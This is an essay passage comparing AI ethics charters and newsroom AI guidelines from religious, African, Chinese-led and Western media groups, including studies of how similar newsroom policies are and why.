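Editors almost anywhere would accept the duties on facts and privacy, and these apply easily to AI. The clause on symbols is more contentious. According to the charter, denigrating religious beliefs is an immoral abuse of free expression, so an AI search engine that followed it would probably leave the Danish cartoons out of a summary. But the same clause protects national symbols, so a Thai official could cite it against a chatbot that summarises the BBC's profile of the king, although that dispute is about political power rather than religion.

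The forum also wanted its principles to have legal force. It recommended a single international law on media ethics, and national and international laws against hatred that would treat offending outlets and individuals as criminals. Officials would publish lists of offenders to isolate them from the profession. It is hard to see how journalists could work free of all pressure while a government kept such a list. These proposals go well beyond a voluntary charter and are close to what the Talloires delegates feared in 1981.

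Other recommendations would help reporters, such as the forum's call for governments to make it a crime to attack correspondents or restrict their access to events. Israel's barring of foreign journalists from entering Gaza independently after October 2023 would violate such a law, as would the conduct of several of the governments whose news agencies took part in the forum.

### AI at the Union of OIC News Agencies

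UNA trains journalists to use AI. It says its members are the official national news agencies of OIC states. They range from large services to small ones that struggle to keep a website running. In November 2025 UNA held an online workshop on AI ethics with a Riyadh research centre. Kabar's *Over 350 media professionals discuss ethics of using AI technologies* (2026) reports that UNA's director-general, Mohammed Al-Yami, warned that people design AI systems and choose their data, so the systems can promote political agendas "under the guise of objectivity". He said some give different answers to the same question depending on the political and historical context. He also wanted newsrooms to distinguish between work by people, work with some AI help and work produced entirely by AI.

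Al-Yami's advice, as Kabar reports it, is based on professional standards rather than Islamic teaching, and most of it could have come from the Paris Charter. He also urged journalists to comply with national laws and media regulations. This is ordinary advice in a country with a free press, but it seriously restricts journalists in one that jails people for criticising its rulers.

UNA's own AI products raise harder questions than its workshop did. Its news-sharing platform machine-translates stories from the OIC's three official languages into more than 51 others. UNA has also planned an electronic glossary of terms about Palestinians and their cause. If its engineers built that glossary into the translator, one committee's choice between "barrier" and "wall", for instance, would reach readers in more than fifty languages. The glossary could correct loaded terms from foreign agencies or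 replace them with different loaded terms.

UNA also has a "Fake News Verification Tool" on its website, which compares a claim with "reliable sources". If the tool counts official agencies as reliable, it may label a true report that police shot protesters as false because the official agency has denied it. This is a real risk because UNA is close to governments. UNA's *The Union of OIC News Agencies holds a coordination meeting* (2026) announced a meeting about attacks on member states in the Middle East, at which agencies would discuss combating rumours and "supporting governmental efforts" to save lives and protect facilities. These aims can be sensible during an attack, since false rumours can kill people, but a government can also call an accurate report of its own failures a rumour.

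Saudi Arabia goes further at home. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Sets National AI Rules for Media, Targeting Deepfakes and Misinformation* describes a national charter from the media ministry and SDAIA that works more like a regulation, since it requires outlets to disclose how algorithms rank content and provides penalties for violations.

### The Rome Call and Magnifica Humanitas

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed the best-known Catholic text on AI ethics, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government. Its text, *The Call*, sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. None is specific to news. The closest is impartiality, under which AI systems "must not follow or create biases", but the text leaves open whether a respectful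 title for the Prophet counts as a bias.

Jewish, Christian and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023. In July 2024, leaders from eleven religions met in Hiroshima, where sixteen new signatories joined the Call. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* lists Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith among the traditions that took part.

People accepted the Call's principles for different religious reasons, and its short list made that easier. A Sikh, a Shinto priest and IBM can all endorse "reliability" without giving anything up. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) cites a Pew figure that 85% of the world's people identify with a religious tradition, and concludes that the Call is "representative of most people on the planet". That does not follow, because a Hindu farmer in Bihar, for example, did not choose the Hindu leader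 who signed in Hiroshima and may never have heard of the Call.

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a letter of papal teaching, so it needs no signatories, and Catholics are expected to take it seriously whether or not they were consulted. Days after his election in May 2025, Leo asked for the release of reporters jailed for seeking the truth. That October he told a gathering of news agencies that information is a public good, and asked who directs AI and for what purposes. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, says that people who share AI-generated content have a duty to check that it is true. A Catholic editor can find firm support for verification and press freedom in the Church's statements, but less help with how a translation tool should handle another religion's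 sacred terms.

Some Muslim scholars have responded to the encyclical. *The Honored Children of Adam* (Akhtar, 2026) gives a Muslim reading of it, and its title recalls a verse of the Qur'an in which God honours Adam's descendants. Catholics usually base human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image, so Catholics and Muslims can defend the same idea from different scriptures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rediscovery of the Human* (Ali Bari and Popova, 2026) is another Islamic reflection. An American journal published both essays and reprinted the Riyadh Charter in the same issue.

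### Did governments or believers write these texts?

Critics can reasonably object that governments wrote several of these texts and then presented them as the values of a faith. States approved the Riyadh Charter after a state agency had helped to finalise it. ICESCO says that its process included civil society and the general public. However, AZERTAC's *At Global AI Summit* (2024) lists the partners AlMalik thanked at the launch as two universities, a Saudi government commission, and experts and researchers from member states. The list includes no religious body or journalists' union. UNA is a union of state media. Saudi Arabia hosts it and gave it a grant of about $3.2 million, and in January 2025 the acting head of the Saudi Press Agency was also acting chairman of its executive council, according to Kabar's *Sixth session of General Assembly of Union of OIC News Agencies* (2025).

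The charter for satellite television that the Arab League approved in February 2008 is also a worrying precedent. According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation, it required programmes to respect Arab society's religion, ethics and ideas about the family. Member states could withdraw the work permits of media that broke the rules. Al Jazeera called the charter a risk to freedom of expression. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2008) accepted that some regulation of more than 400 channels was not a bad idea in itself, but called Arab governments' record of separating harmful content from free speech "dismal". It left open whether the charter was more than a symbolic gesture. Even so, the charter let governments withdraw a channel's permit on grounds of religion and the family, the two values that most distinguish ICESCO's text from its models.

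Defenders of the Riyadh Charter can fairly reply that governments also negotiated UNESCO's Recommendation, and that few people dismiss it for that reason. But UNESCO does not claim to express what believers hold sacred.

They can also point to support from religious scholars. ICESCO reports that senior scholars praised the charter in Doha in May 2025, at a session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, the OIC's body for Islamic law. It says some of them wanted the academy to send the charter to all 57 OIC states. AlMalik was rapporteur of that session and chaired the committee drafting its decisions, so the praise is weaker evidence than an independent review would be.

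Governments are not the only source of religious media ethics. The Muslim Council of Elders' *The 20 Principles Charter* (2020) came from a convention organised by a council of Muslim scholars, and more than 200 Arab media professionals signed it. Reis (2020), in *Arab Media Convention announces a Code of Ethics for media professionals*, reports that a Muslim judge and a Catholic monsignor introduced it together in Abu Dhabi. The signatories may not have written the charter, but they at least accepted it themselves.

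The objection matters most for vague terms such as "Islamic identity", because somebody has to interpret them. It does not make any of the principles false, and a ban on invented quotations is sound even if a ministry proposed it. ICESCO's charter includes redress for people whom AI harms, which is more than many charters offer. It also proposes a committee to monitor AI, but that committee would advise policymakers, and a believer who disagreed with an official's interpretation of Islamic identity would have no obvious way to challenge it.

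The Rome Call has a different authorship problem, because Microsoft and IBM, which were among its first signatories, make products that it is supposed to restrain. Their participation makes engineers more likely to read the principles, but it also makes the principles less likely to place much of a burden on the companies.

### Can one text speak for a divided faith?

Sunni and Shia Muslims have different religious authorities, and each branch has several schools of law. The Muslim World League addresses these differences with the Charter of Makkah, a statement on coexistence that it says muftis and scholars "from various schools of thought and sects" endorsed. UNA has promoted another charter on building bridges between those schools, and the Muslim World League (2026) says that UNA credited this charter with a historic scholarly consensus. These texts show that scholars from different sects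 can agree on some things. The vote on the Riyadh Charter is similar evidence about states, since ICESCO's members include both Saudi Arabia and Iran.

Such agreements can still leave people out. In 1985 the Fiqh Academy, whose scholars later praised the Riyadh Charter, ruled that Ahmadis are not Muslims, so a promise to protect Islamic identity may not cover an Ahmadi journalist's. A papal encyclical has a clearer author, but many Catholics disagree with popes on moral questions, and Protestant and Orthodox Christians do not accept the pope's authority to teach them.

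A religious charter can be useful without settling every dispute within a faith. In the Lahore case, an AI news system could follow the Jeddah Charter's clause on religious symbols by describing the post without quoting it, while still reporting that Muslims disagree about whether a court should punish the man.

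## Principles from African and Chinese-led media groups

Between September 2025 and November 2026, South African editors, a network of African women journalists and China's state news agency each issued principles for AI in the media. None of them started from a religion. All three complained that a few companies build AI mostly from rich countries' data and leave everyone else to use the result. African officials make the same complaint. Haddadi, the deputy chair of the African Union Commission, said in a *Keynote Statement* to a summit in Cape Town in September 2025 that Africans were "no longer willing to just be consumers" of AI designed elsewhere.

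The three groups differ most over the state. The South African editors want both public money and protection from governments, the women's network hardly mentions governments, and the Chinese plan comes from a government-run agency.

### The Johannesburg Declaration

The South African National Editors' Forum and the watchdog group Media Monitoring Africa held the M20 summit in Johannesburg on 1 and 2 September 2025, while South Africa chaired the G20 group of large economies. The summit was independent of the G20. With input from partners, the two hosts compiled the *M20 Johannesburg Declaration* (M20 Summit, 2025) from participants' policy briefs, and the summit endorsed it. The hosts had the most control over the wording, but they also published the briefs, so readers can look up the arguments behind its demands.

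The declaration has 49 endorsers. Many are South African, and others include the Kenyan Editors Guild, press groups from Indonesia, Bangladesh and Nepal, and European media-aid organisations such as BBC Media Action. Two public bodies, the South African Broadcasting Corporation and the country's information regulator, also endorsed it, so the editors evidently don't regard every state-funded outlet as an arm of the government. No developer of large AI models endorsed it, so the demand that AI companies pay for journalism comes only from the side that would be paid.

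The drafters start from human rights. They call independent journalism "a vital public good" and fundamental to people's right of access to information. UNESCO's negotiators had declined to call such access a right in 2021. The drafters also present their text as continuing the Windhoek Declaration of 1991 and its 2021 successor, so their view of press freedom is hard to dismiss as a European import.

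They ask journalists to treat AI as "a story about power, not just technology and hype", and to report on who controls it, who pays for it and whose data are missing from it. They want common criteria for working out what AI companies owe for news content. They also want AI frameworks "grounded in human rights, democratic values and accountability" that support cultural and linguistic diversity. The Paris Charter makes similar commitments, but the South African text is more specific about diversity. In it, they call for investment in open-source models, local datasets and tools for indigenous languages and other languages with little digital text.

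In other clauses, the editors ask the G20's leaders to fund media-led AI tools in the Global South, avoid locking Africa into dependence on foreign technology, and pay for independent reviews of how AI systems affect news. These reviews would probably bother publishers less than the evaluation clause that kept WAN-IFRA from endorsing the Paris Charter, since no newsroom would have to wait for a result. Public money could give governments influence over the news, so the editors also ask for "strong guarantees of editorial independence," but don't explain how a newspaper could enforce them against the ministry that pays it.

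The declaration also does not try to record what most Africans believe. For example, it calls for action against online abuse of women and LGBTQ+ journalists, although many African states criminalise same-sex relationships and Uganda's 2023 law allows the death penalty in some cases. A conservative editor in Kampala might call this clause an imposition by liberals in Johannesburg, but a gay reporter in the same newsroom would have more reason to complain if the drafters had left it out. The drafters took a side on this issue, but the declaration never mentions blasphemy or other religious disputes.

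G20 leaders are not obliged to follow the declaration, but the editors proposed a framework to track the leaders' yearly commitments on journalism, which would make it easier to see which demands they ignored.

### A toolkit from African women journalists

African Women in Media, which endorsed the declaration, published its own *Guidelines for the Ethical and Responsible Use of AI* in January 2026. The guidelines mostly cover the daily work of journalists who have to use AI tools. In the preamble, the group takes an "African feminist and decolonial standpoint" and rejects "one-size-fits-all, Western-centric models of AI governance".

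The organisation used participatory action research, a method in which the people under study help produce the findings. It ran focus groups and surveys with women journalists across Africa, compared the results with existing literature and used them to write rules. It quotes women from Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Djibouti and Sierra Leone, but gives no sample size and no breakdown of the answers. The research is therefore good evidence that these problems occur, but weak evidence of how common they are.

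This matters most for the toolkit's central claim, that women do a disproportionate share of "corrective labour", the work of fixing an AI tool's errors, invented facts, stereotypes and mispronounced names. A manager who sees a draft appear in seconds may not notice the two hours spent repairing it. The toolkit recommends that journalists log the tool, the problem and the time each correction took. If a one-hour task needs 30 minutes of correction, the editor should allow 90 minutes. Freelancers should be able to charge extra for repairing an AI draft. If one tool's output needs 50% more correction than another's, the newsroom has a reason to drop that tool. A newsroom that kept such a log for a few months would also find out whether women there do more of this work.

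Because it emphasises care, the charter sets a timetable for responding to deepfakes and cloned voices that target a journalist. Within 24 hours, the newsroom saves the evidence and asks platforms to remove the material. Within 48 hours, it puts the journalist in touch with a lawyer, a counsellor and a digital security expert, and within a week it reviews how well the response worked. Charters on AI and journalism usually concentrate on newsrooms' duties to their audiences, but this one also covers their duties to staff. It protects staff who would rather not use AI from being penalised for their scepticism.

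The toolkit addresses community through "ground truthing", which requires journalists to check AI output with sources on the ground for any story about a particular community, place or local culture. AI may help with drafts but may not write complete articles. Journalists also may not use it as their main research tool on subjects such as female genital mutilation, where the organisation believes models lack reliable local data.

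Before buying a tool, editors are supposed to test it with their own prompts. They might ask for a paragraph about a successful entrepreneur in Senegal to see whether the tool makes the entrepreneur a man by default, or have a synthetic presenter introduce herself as Ngozi Mbithe to check the pronunciation. They should also ask for an account of a conflict in their region to see whether the tool refuses or gives a skewed version. The seller should document the geographic, linguistic and demographic make-up of the training data. Large AI companies rarely publish this in useful detail, and a radio station with eight employees has little power to insist, so the prompt tests are probably more useful than the documentation requirement.

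Much of this would also suit a British newsroom. Most Western guidelines include human review, disclosure and fact-checking, and the toolkit's definition of responsible AI refers to human rights principles. Its criticism is therefore less of universal principles than of who writes the rules and whose work they overlook. A single text for a whole continent could itself be one-size-fits-all. To address this, the organisation calls the toolkit a "living document" for newsrooms to criticise and adapt, and includes a shorter plan for those with ten staff or fewer.

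### The Beijing Consensus

Xinhua, China's state news agency, and the Beijing city government organised the World Media Summit, held in Beijing from 5 to 9 November 2026. Xinhua's *7th World Media Summit opens in Beijing* (2026) reports nearly 500 delegates from 112 countries and regions. The keynote speaker was Li Shulei, who heads the Communist Party's publicity department. According to the China Media Project, a research group, Xinhua belongs to China's cabinet and is subject to that department's controls on public opinion.

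The organisers announced the Beijing Consensus at the opening ceremony on 7 November, with two days of the summit left. Xinhua's English report uses the word "adopted", but the Chinese report, *第七届世界媒体峰会发布北京共识* (Bai and Wu, 2026), uses a word that means "released". Neither report describes a vote or names a drafter.

Xinhua's reports paraphrase the Consensus in four short paragraphs, and the Japanese version, *第７回世界メディアサミット、北京コンセンサスを発表* (2026), is labelled "summary". Two of the paragraphs contain commitments. Delegates promise to spread the responsible use of AI so that it benefits media in countries at every stage of development. They also promise to be objective and fair, resist false information and build channels for rational dialogue about global problems. The other two paragraphs are about the importance of AI and of the summit. The summary does not mention democracy, human rights,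 censorship or editorial independence, though the full text may be longer.

The first summit, in 2009, produced a stronger statement. UPI (2009) reported that its 170 media organisations wanted accurate and impartial news to promote "the transparency and accountability of governments and public institutions". Trend published the whole statement (*Full text of World Media Summit Joint Statement*, 2009). According to the Taipei Times (2009), the Associated Press, Reuters, the BBC, News Corp and Google had agreed to co-host the meeting, which may explain why the statement mentioned government accountability. By contrast, when Xinhua hosted official news services from Central Asia in 2023 for a different "Beijing Consensus", the China Media Project reported that the organisers had not released its full text.

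### The standards plan and its members

The summit's more practical product was the Global Media Initiative for the Joint Development of AI Application Standards, which Xinhua launched with 22 initial participants, including itself. Over about two years, they plan to write standards for different uses of AI in the media and test them in their own newsrooms. They also plan a global database of AI applications, described in Chinese as a library of example cases. It would therefore show a small agency how others use AI but would not supply training data or a model.

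Zhou (2026), in *全球媒体人工智能应用标准共建计划正式启动*, reports that the group will start from Xinhua's existing standards and practice, then adjust them to the needs of different countries and outlets. Xinhua's English reports on the launch omit this detail. Whoever supplies the first draft has a large advantage in any negotiation, because the others must argue for each change. In Beijing that role went to Xinhua, the organiser, whereas UNESCO gave it to independent experts.

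Many Western executives attended the summit. Xinhua's *World media leaders urge stronger oversight, inclusive cooperation amid AI-driven transformation* (2026) describes a dialogue with executives from the Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and CNN. Paul Bascobert, the president of Reuters, told the opening ceremony, "We automate tasks. We do not automate judgment." However, attending the summit did not mean joining the plan, and none of these remarks commits a company to the standards.

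Xinhua's reports name eight of the 22 participants:

- Xinhua, People's Daily and China Media Group, from China
- TASS, the Russian state agency
- Bernama, the Malaysian national agency
- Tunis Afrique Presse, the Tunisian state agency
- the Union of OIC News Agencies (UNA)
- Independent Media, a private South African newspaper and website group

The four Western companies are not among these eight. They could be among the fourteen that are not named, but Xinhua would have had strong reason to mention Reuters if it had joined.

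Independent Media is the only one of the eight that is neither an official outlet nor an association of official outlets, but Chinese state-linked investors took a 20% stake in it in 2013. In 2018 it ended a column by the journalist Azad Essa just after he criticised China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and Essa blamed the Chinese stake. The company did not endorse the Johannesburg Declaration, but each of the two texts has prominent South African media organisations supporting it.

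### Four texts compared

The table sets the three texts beside the Paris Charter. The last column covers the standards plan and Xinhua's summary of the Consensus.

| | Paris Charter | Johannesburg Declaration | African Women in Media toolkit | Beijing Consensus and plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from government | People in the newsroom make editorial decisions | Opposes censorship and political interference; wants safeguards on public funding | No rule | No rule; a state agency leads the plan |
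| Democracy | A cornerstone of the preamble; AI governance must respect democratic values | AI frameworks must rest on democratic values | No rule | No mention |
| Access to technology | Not among the ten principles | Open-source models and investment in the Global South | Fair access inside each newsroom, including for freelancers | The main commitment, for media in every country |
| Diversity of training data | AI development should reflect the diversity of people and cultures | Local datasets and less-resourced languages | Ask sellers what data they used; test for stereotypes | No mention |
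| Accuracy | Trace sources; separate real from synthetic images | Expose AI errors, deepfakes and disinformation campaigns | Check names, dates and figures against primary sources | Resist false information; protect authenticity |

The Paris Charter is weakest on access to technology, where the Beijing summit was strongest. A press-freedom group in Paris may not have thought much about newsrooms that cannot afford AI tools, but this was the main worry for many delegates in Beijing. One of the summit's clearest demands on training data came from a Western guest, AFP chairman Fabrice Fries, who wanted models to learn from data that reflect the diversity of human societies and perspectives.

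All four texts support accuracy, but they might not all protect the same story. Suppose police shoot demonstrators, a local reporter has video of it, and the national news agency denies that it happened. Under the Paris Charter, the editor would trace the video's origin and take responsibility for the decision to publish it. The Johannesburg declaration was also written partly to resist political interference. The women's toolkit sensibly recommends finding witnesses, but it offers no guidance for an editor under pressure from a minister. Xinhua's summary commits the media to resisting false information, a line that both the minister and the editor could cite. Many of the plan's known members are official agencies, so it's fair to worry about whose version their standards would treat as authentic.

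### The case for the Beijing plan

Its supporters want to help make the rules. Xinhua's *Global South delegates seek stronger voice at World Media Summit in Beijing* (2026) quotes Najeh Missaoui, who runs Tunis Afrique Presse, as saying that "the Global South will have a hand in shaping the rules for AI". UNA's director-general, Mohammed Al-Yami, hopes that outlets "of different sizes and with different resources" will be able to apply the standards. Aminath Namza, who chairs the public broadcaster in the Maldives, pointed out that many models learn mainly from societies with a larger digital presence and may not reflect the languages and realities of small nations. She asked that such countries contribute to both the technology and "the principles governing it".

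Some of the other arguments are practical ones that an editor at the Associated Press could accept. *How the world's press confronts AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports a warning from the head of Belarus's state news agency that technology companies move much faster than national laws. The agency head also wanted common standards for labelling synthetic content and protecting copyright, and fair access to AI in every region. The head of TASS argued that people must keep the final say in editing, according to Xinhua's *世界媒体峰会为完善全球传播治理汇聚力量* (2026).

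The organiser's own reporters chose these quotations, so they are poor evidence of what delegates thought of the plan overall, but better evidence of why an agency would join. A Tunisian manager whose staff use American chatbots has no say in how those chatbots treat Tunisia, and Xinhua offered a place in the discussion. The South African editors make the same complaint about dependence independently of Beijing, so it would be wrong to treat the complaint as Chinese propaganda.

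### The case against

Press-freedom groups mostly object to the organiser. Cédric Alviani of RSF told Noubel (2019) that Xinhua designs, organises and funds the summit alone. In a report the same year, RSF accused China of building a "new world media order" to deter criticism of itself. These comments are about earlier summits and Chinese media policy in general, not the 2026 plan, and RSF has the rival Paris Charter to promote. But Chinese officials have described the summit's purpose in similar terms. According to Lingua Sinica's *Xinhua Hosts Reuters, AP and AFP in Beijing*, Xinhua's president wrote before the first meeting that the summit answered the party leadership's demand for "strengthening external propaganda".

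*Supporting relevance* (2026), published by EBA, a Swedish expert group on foreign aid, describes China's media diplomacy as part of a drive for "discourse power", roughly the ability to decide how the world talks about a subject. In response, it proposes supporting independent outlets that serve their own communities rather than holding a competing summit. The South African editors asked the G20 to fund something similar.

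China launched a 29-country body for AI cooperation in Shanghai in July 2026, and Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) raises the concern that the political limits on Chinese models could spread to systems abroad. The media plan could become one way for those limits to spread, though its published aims don't require participants to use a Chinese model or follow Chinese censorship rules.

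Western media executives help make the summit look like a gathering of the whole profession by attending, yet the China Media Project complained that the big outlets attended an earlier one without covering it. An executive who speaks in Beijing can reasonably argue that talking to Xinhua is better than ignoring it, but the argument would be more convincing if the company's reporters also examined how Xinhua used the event.

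### Applying the test of imposition to Beijing

If a rule is imposed when people cannot challenge and change it, the Beijing plan does not seem imposed on foreign news agencies so far. They joined voluntarily, can presumably leave, and have two years to argue over the content. Tunis Afrique Presse arguably has more influence over this plan than it had over the Paris Charter, which RSF's commission wrote.

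This could change if help came with conditions. Xinhua's editor-in-chief, Lyu Yansong, urged the media to share open-source models and training resources. A poor agency that came to depend on such help from Xinhua could hardly reject Xinhua's standards, even if they were formally voluntary. European donors could similarly press African newsrooms to accept the Johannesburg Declaration. Several of its endorsers support media in poorer countries, although nothing in the text suggests that they make accepting the declaration a condition of that support.

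Readers had no direct part in writing any of the four texts, though African Women in Media does ask newsrooms to survey their audiences and consult local groups about AI tools.

The largest difference is in how freely journalists can object. A reporter in Johannesburg can attack the declaration in print, and her editor is free not to follow it. Xinhua's reporters cannot publicly reject the party's guidance on news, and Chinese law also restricts what AI systems may produce. The test therefore counts more heavily against Beijing than against the other three, because the people most bound by the plan's starting point are the least able to challenge it.

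The participants could answer much of this criticism by publishing the full Consensus and the Xinhua standards they are starting from, recording objections, and letting outlets that no government controls propose changes. They could also test the draft on a difficult case. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that none of the Chinese chatbots RSF asked about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017, gave any information about him. Under a standard that protects "the authenticity of information", that should count as a failure.

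## Comparing newsroom guidelines across countries

Many news organisations also write AI policies for their own staff. These policies are usually more specific than a charter, and an editor can enforce them. If newsrooms in very different countries had separately arrived at the same rules, that would be better evidence of shared values than signatures on a charter. Researchers who collected and compared these policies found many similarities, but mostly among outlets in Europe and North America.

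### What 52 policies contain

For *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2025) chose twelve countries where they already knew of at least one AI policy, and emailed 207 news organisations, mostly leading ones of their type. Of these, 127 never replied, eleven had no policy, seven were still writing one and ten would not share theirs. That left 52 policies, all written by the autumn of 2023. Eleven were German, one was Indian and one Brazilian, and the rest came from other European countries, Canada and the United States.

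Two coders separately answered 35 questions about each policy, such as whether staff must disclose their use of AI. They disagreed on only 68 of 1,820 answers, so the counts describe the texts reliably.

| What the policy does | Policies (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Calls for disclosure of AI use | 47 |
| Lists permitted uses | 45 |
| Requires human supervision | 44 |
| Mentions journalistic values | 37 |
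| Lists banned uses | 35 |
| Mentions data privacy | 28 |
| Mentions protection of sources | 28 |
| Mentions algorithmic bias | 19 |
| Mentions dependence on technology companies | 5 |
| Mentions any means of enforcement | 4 |

The policies differ more in their details. Of the 47 that call for disclosure, 39 don't specify how to tell readers, and only 34 of the 52 require a person to check AI-generated text every time.

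Becker and colleagues treat a feature as evidence of similarity if more than 60% of the policies handle it the same way, and almost two-thirds of the features met that threshold. The threshold is low for a yes-or-no question, where the more common answer always gets at least half. Policies also count as similar when they leave out the same topic. For instance, 33 policies, or 63% of the sample, don't mention algorithmic bias, so that feature would meet the threshold.

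The coders had no question about blasphemy, criticism of rulers or social harmony, so the study cannot show whether newsrooms agree on the subjects that most divide their audiences. Religion comes up in rules against discrimination, but an editor can't use a ban on discriminating against Muslims to decide whether an AI summary of the Lahore case should repeat the offending words. Very few policies mentioned local and cultural diversity, and those did so only briefly. None discussed asking audiences what they thought of the outlet's use of AI.

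### Differences between countries and owners

The preprint of the same study, by Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), gives results for each country. All seven Swedish policies mention protecting sources, compared with one of the four Dutch ones. Three of the four British policies and three of the four Dutch ones mention algorithmic bias, but none of the four Finnish ones do. National law or public debate might explain these differences. But when a country has only four policies in the study, one editor's decision to mention a topic changes the result by 25 percentage points.

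The policies aren't all independent of each other either. The seven Swedish policies include those of the media group Bonnier, its newspaper Dagens Nyheter, and two papers that then belonged to Schibsted, a Norwegian group whose policy is also in the sample.

Ownership seems to matter more. Of the 39 commercial organisations, 30 list both permitted and banned uses, compared with four of the 13 public-service or public-interest ones. An earlier study of guidelines for immersive journalism found stricter ethical rules at public broadcasters, but Becker and colleagues did not find this for AI. They do report that public bodies put more emphasis on supervising the algorithm itself and not only its output, but the difference is small. Four of the 13 public bodies require such supervision, compared with ten of the 39 commercial ones if we include those that require it only sometimes.

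Outlets also differ in which uses of AI they mention. According to *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025), the Süddeutsche Zeitung in Munich names content moderation as a use for AI, while The Guardian encourages staff to use AI for marketing ideas but doesn't mention ideas for news stories.

### A wider search with the same gap

In *Guiding the Way*, De-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds (2024) looked for published guidelines from any country through search engines, experts and recommendations. They kept 37 documents from 17 countries. Twenty came from Europe, twelve from North America, two each from South America and Asia, and one from New Zealand. None came from Africa or the Middle East. A few are not newsroom policies, including those from the software company Adobe and the British regulator Ofcom.

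The newest document in the study dates from October 2023, so the study covers only the first wave of guidelines. African Women in Media, for example, published its toolkit more than two years later. De-Lima-Santos and colleagues also searched only in languages they speak, which they acknowledge may have narrowed the sample. They could easily have missed an Arabic or Swahili policy on an outlet's website.

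The researchers used a program that groups words that often appear together, and found three themes, which were responsible development of AI, editors' control over it, and protection of users and creators. The documents overlapped so much that the program could not give some of them a main theme. Only European documents concentrated on protecting users. In the Reuters Institute interview *AI newsroom guidelines look very similar, says a researcher who studied them*, Tomás Dodds, who co-wrote the study, linked the European interest in privacy to European Union regulation. The study's clearest examples are British, but Britain kept most of the EU's data-protection law when it left, so his explanation could still be right.

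### How organisations come to resemble each other

Both groups of researchers explain the similarity through isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. In a 1983 article, the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways this happens. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure, for instance from a law, cultural expectations or an organisation that others depend on. Mimetic isomorphism is copying, which is most likely when people are unsure what to do and someone else looks successful. Normative isomorphism comes from a shared profession, as people with similar training move between employers and meet at the same conferences.

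All three could have affected AI policies. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, editors suddenly needed rules for a technology few of them understood. The people who worked on AI in newsrooms were a small community, and many met through programmes such as the JournalismAI initiative at the London School of Economics. Newsroom leaders and policy experts who advised Columbia Journalism Review on writing an AI policy sensibly recommended regular contact with people at other outlets, which also makes policies more alike.

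Newsrooms might also have reached the same rules without influencing each other. Chatbots invent facts in every country, and most journalists already believed they should publish only what they have checked. Editors in Oslo and Manila could each conclude from this that a person must review AI output.

### Imposition, imitation or agreement

Similar texts could therefore result from imposition, imitation or real agreement, and each would leave different evidence.

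| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Imposition | Laws, funding contracts or owners' orders that require particular rules, and editors who could not refuse |
| Imitation | Later policies that repeat an earlier one's phrases, odd details or mistakes, and editors who name their model |
| Agreement | Editors who reached a rule separately, give their own reasons for it and apply it alike to a hard case |

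Publication dates are the easiest evidence to get, but they show only which newsrooms could have copied others, not whether they did. Becker and colleagues could date 33 of their policies, and 29 of those came out in 2023. This is consistent with copying, but also with many editors facing the same problem at once. De-Lima-Santos and colleagues think that early Western policies became an "anchor point" for the rest of the world, but their own dates complicate this account. The Brazilian site Núcleo published its policy on 18 May 2023, before the first AI guidelines in their list from The Guardian, the Canadian broadcaster CBC or Le Parisien. Ten of the 32 European and North American documents came out after Núcleo's.

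Borrowed wording would be stronger evidence. In the 2023 preprint, Becker and colleagues split every policy into sequences of five words, after removing common words such as "the". If *A* and *B* list how often each sequence occurs in two policies, the distance between the policies is

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no shared sequence have a distance of 1. If two policies each contain 100 sequences, none repeated, and share 40 of them, the distance is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6. Most pairs of AI policies were more than 0.6 apart, while most pairs of ten general editorial codes were between 0.4 and 0.6 apart. The AI policies were therefore less alike in wording than the general codes, which newsrooms had had much longer to borrow from.

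The finding that editorial codes from different countries share about half of their five-word sequences is hard to believe, so the comparison is more reliable than the figures themselves. The test also probably missed borrowing between languages. The researchers machine-translated 31 of the 52 policies, and a sentence that an editor had copied from English into Swedish would often be worded differently when translated back. The policies did cluster by language. The peer-reviewed version of the study omits this test.

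*Guiding the Way* quotes the same sentence from two Dutch outlets, the news agency ANP and the newspaper de Volkskrant, that AI texts "may look promising as much as they may contain errors", but doesn't comment on the match. Unless the paper attributes the sentence to the wrong outlet, one copied it from the other or both took it from a third source.

A few interviews help show how newsrooms developed their guidelines. *Policies in Parallel?* reports, from one author's fieldwork, that the guidelines of the BBC and the Bavarian broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk were an important inspiration for others. Dodds told the Reuters Institute that editors-in-chief or parent companies had written many guidelines without consulting their journalists. This is a kind of imposition, but by management on employees rather than by one region on another. Dodds did most of his research in well-funded Dutch newsrooms.

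None of the researchers in these studies collected funders' conditions, which would be the best evidence that guidelines are imposed across borders. Such conditions matter because smaller media companies depend on technology platforms' money to experiment with AI, as de-Lima-Santos and colleagues note. A grant agreement that required a particular policy would show that the funder had imposed it on that newsroom.

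In the preprint, Becker and colleagues invoked Occam's razor to argue that copying was the simplest explanation for the similar policies. In the 2025 version, they accept that shared values such as accuracy and independence could also have produced the similarities, and leave the question to further research. The later position is better because, although copying explains the shared sentence in the Dutch policies, any newsroom could think of checking a machine's work without copying the idea from another.

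In Europe and North America, both imitation and agreement probably played a part. The evidence for the rest of the world is much weaker. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review of 30 research papers, reports that later policies borrow from those of the Global North without necessarily addressing local concerns, but neither of the two large comparisons traces any African, Asian or Latin American policy to the policy it was based on.

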